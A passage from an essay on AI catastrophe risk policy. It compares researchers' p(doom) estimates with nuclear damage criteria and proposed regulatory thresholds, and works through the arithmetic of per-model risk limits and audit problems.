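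Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that companies can build it safely, and he promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replied that Amodei had not explained why he believed it could be safe, or why he expected to notice if he was wrong. He wanted Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every country and company joined it. A yes would suggest that Amodei is continuing because of competitors, rather than because he has accepted the risk for the sake of the benefits.

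The year's events fit an explanation in which competition and expected benefits kept the companies going, while faster progress and a serious incident made them more cautious. The stated probabilities mattered most to people who had not heard them before.

### How a p(doom) differs from a damage criterion

Critics who compare p(doom) to the numbers used in nuclear planning need to specify which numbers they mean. McNamara's assured-destruction percentages were official requirements, so they are a poor comparison for a researcher's estimate. The table also includes thresholds that companies or regulators might use to decide whether an AI model can go ahead.

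| | Assured-destruction criterion | p(doom) | AI risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on it | Secretary of defense | Any individual | Company or regulator |
| What it is | Share of people and industry to destroy in retaliation | Belief about the chance of catastrophe | Level at which work must wait or stop |
| Deaths | Inflicted on purpose if war comes | Accidental, or caused by misuse | Accidental, or caused by misuse |
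| Desired result | Reach the number | Lower the number | Stay below the level |
| Direct effect | Justifies a number of weapons | None | Permits or blocks a model |

Hubinger's position is morally very different from that of the officers who planned nuclear war. They had orders to prepare attacks that would kill tens of millions of people. Nobody has orders to cause the catastrophe whose probability he estimates, and he works to prevent it. Anscombe's charge of planning murder would not apply to him, but a charge of recklessness might, as it would to anyone who knowingly exposes other people to a large risk without their consent.

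Nuclear casualty estimates leave out the chance of war, while stated probabilities of AI catastrophe leave out the number of deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10 percent chance of killing everyone means 800 million expected deaths. That is more than the worldwide total Ellsberg remembered, but his figure assumed that war had occurred, so it would need to be multiplied by the chance of that war for a fair comparison.

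Nuclear casualty estimates were also kept secret, whereas AI researchers post their estimates on social media. Among the ways a number might make mass death easier to accept, secrecy therefore applies least to p(doom), and comparison with something worse probably applies most.

### Thresholds as the closer match

A threshold is more like a damage criterion than a stated probability is, because an institution acts on it. Amodei's proposed law would let regulators block the release, training or internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk. A qualified agency would also set capability levels that a company could not exceed without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he suggests no values for these levels; McNamara's criterion also began without a number.

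A company could treat meeting a threshold as a substitute for deciding whether to proceed, as the planners in Omaha did with the damage requirements. Mowshowitz supports independent audits of companies' risk assessments but asks who would decide whether an assessment was good enough. He fears that a company could write a report that satisfied the rules without making its models safer. He says Anthropic already writes one safety framework to comply with a California law and keeps another as its real policy.

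Thresholds can also restrain institutions, as McNamara's restrained the Air Force. An AI threshold would be more valuable if it sometimes kept developers from releasing a model they wanted to release.

Amodei proposed numbers for one rule, which would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successor, except for work on safety. Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period he wants the law to require. Inspectors could easily check whether a company had waited, but the length of the wait doesn't measure risk. Two weeks of careful study might reveal a dangerous flaw that 90 days of routine testing would miss.

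#### A limit on the probability itself

Given the models of Jones and Bostrom, a government might be tempted to set a numerical limit on the chance of catastrophe, such as 1 percent. The attraction is that officials would have to say openly how much risk they were willing to accept. Under a rule against "unacceptable" risk, nobody outside the agency knows whether the limit is one chance in ten or one in a million.

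A limit for each model could nevertheless allow a much larger total risk. If every model has an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of 20 models does so is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%.

To keep the combined risk from 20 models at 1 percent, the risk from each would have to stay below about 0.05 percent. The combined risk would be lower if the models shared the same dangers, since surviving the first would be some evidence that the others were safe. But Google alone released four frontier models in about five weeks, so a regulator would have to cap the combined risk and divide the allowance among competing companies.

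Measurement is a more serious problem. No one can show that a model's risk of causing extinction is 0.05 percent rather than 1 percent, and Lackey faced the same difficulty with the chance of nuclear war. A company under pressure to release a model could choose favourable assumptions until the estimate passed, and the Pentagon's 1974 estimate shows how much assumptions can matter. Limits on abilities that testers can observe, such as breaking into protected computers, would be easier to enforce, though someone would still have to judge how much danger each ability created.

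Sanders and Representative Greg Casar reject choosing an acceptable level of risk. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that they have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". A ban would remove the need to decide what chance of extinction is worth taking. It would still need a definition of "too powerful", which regulators would have to apply before anyone had built the system.
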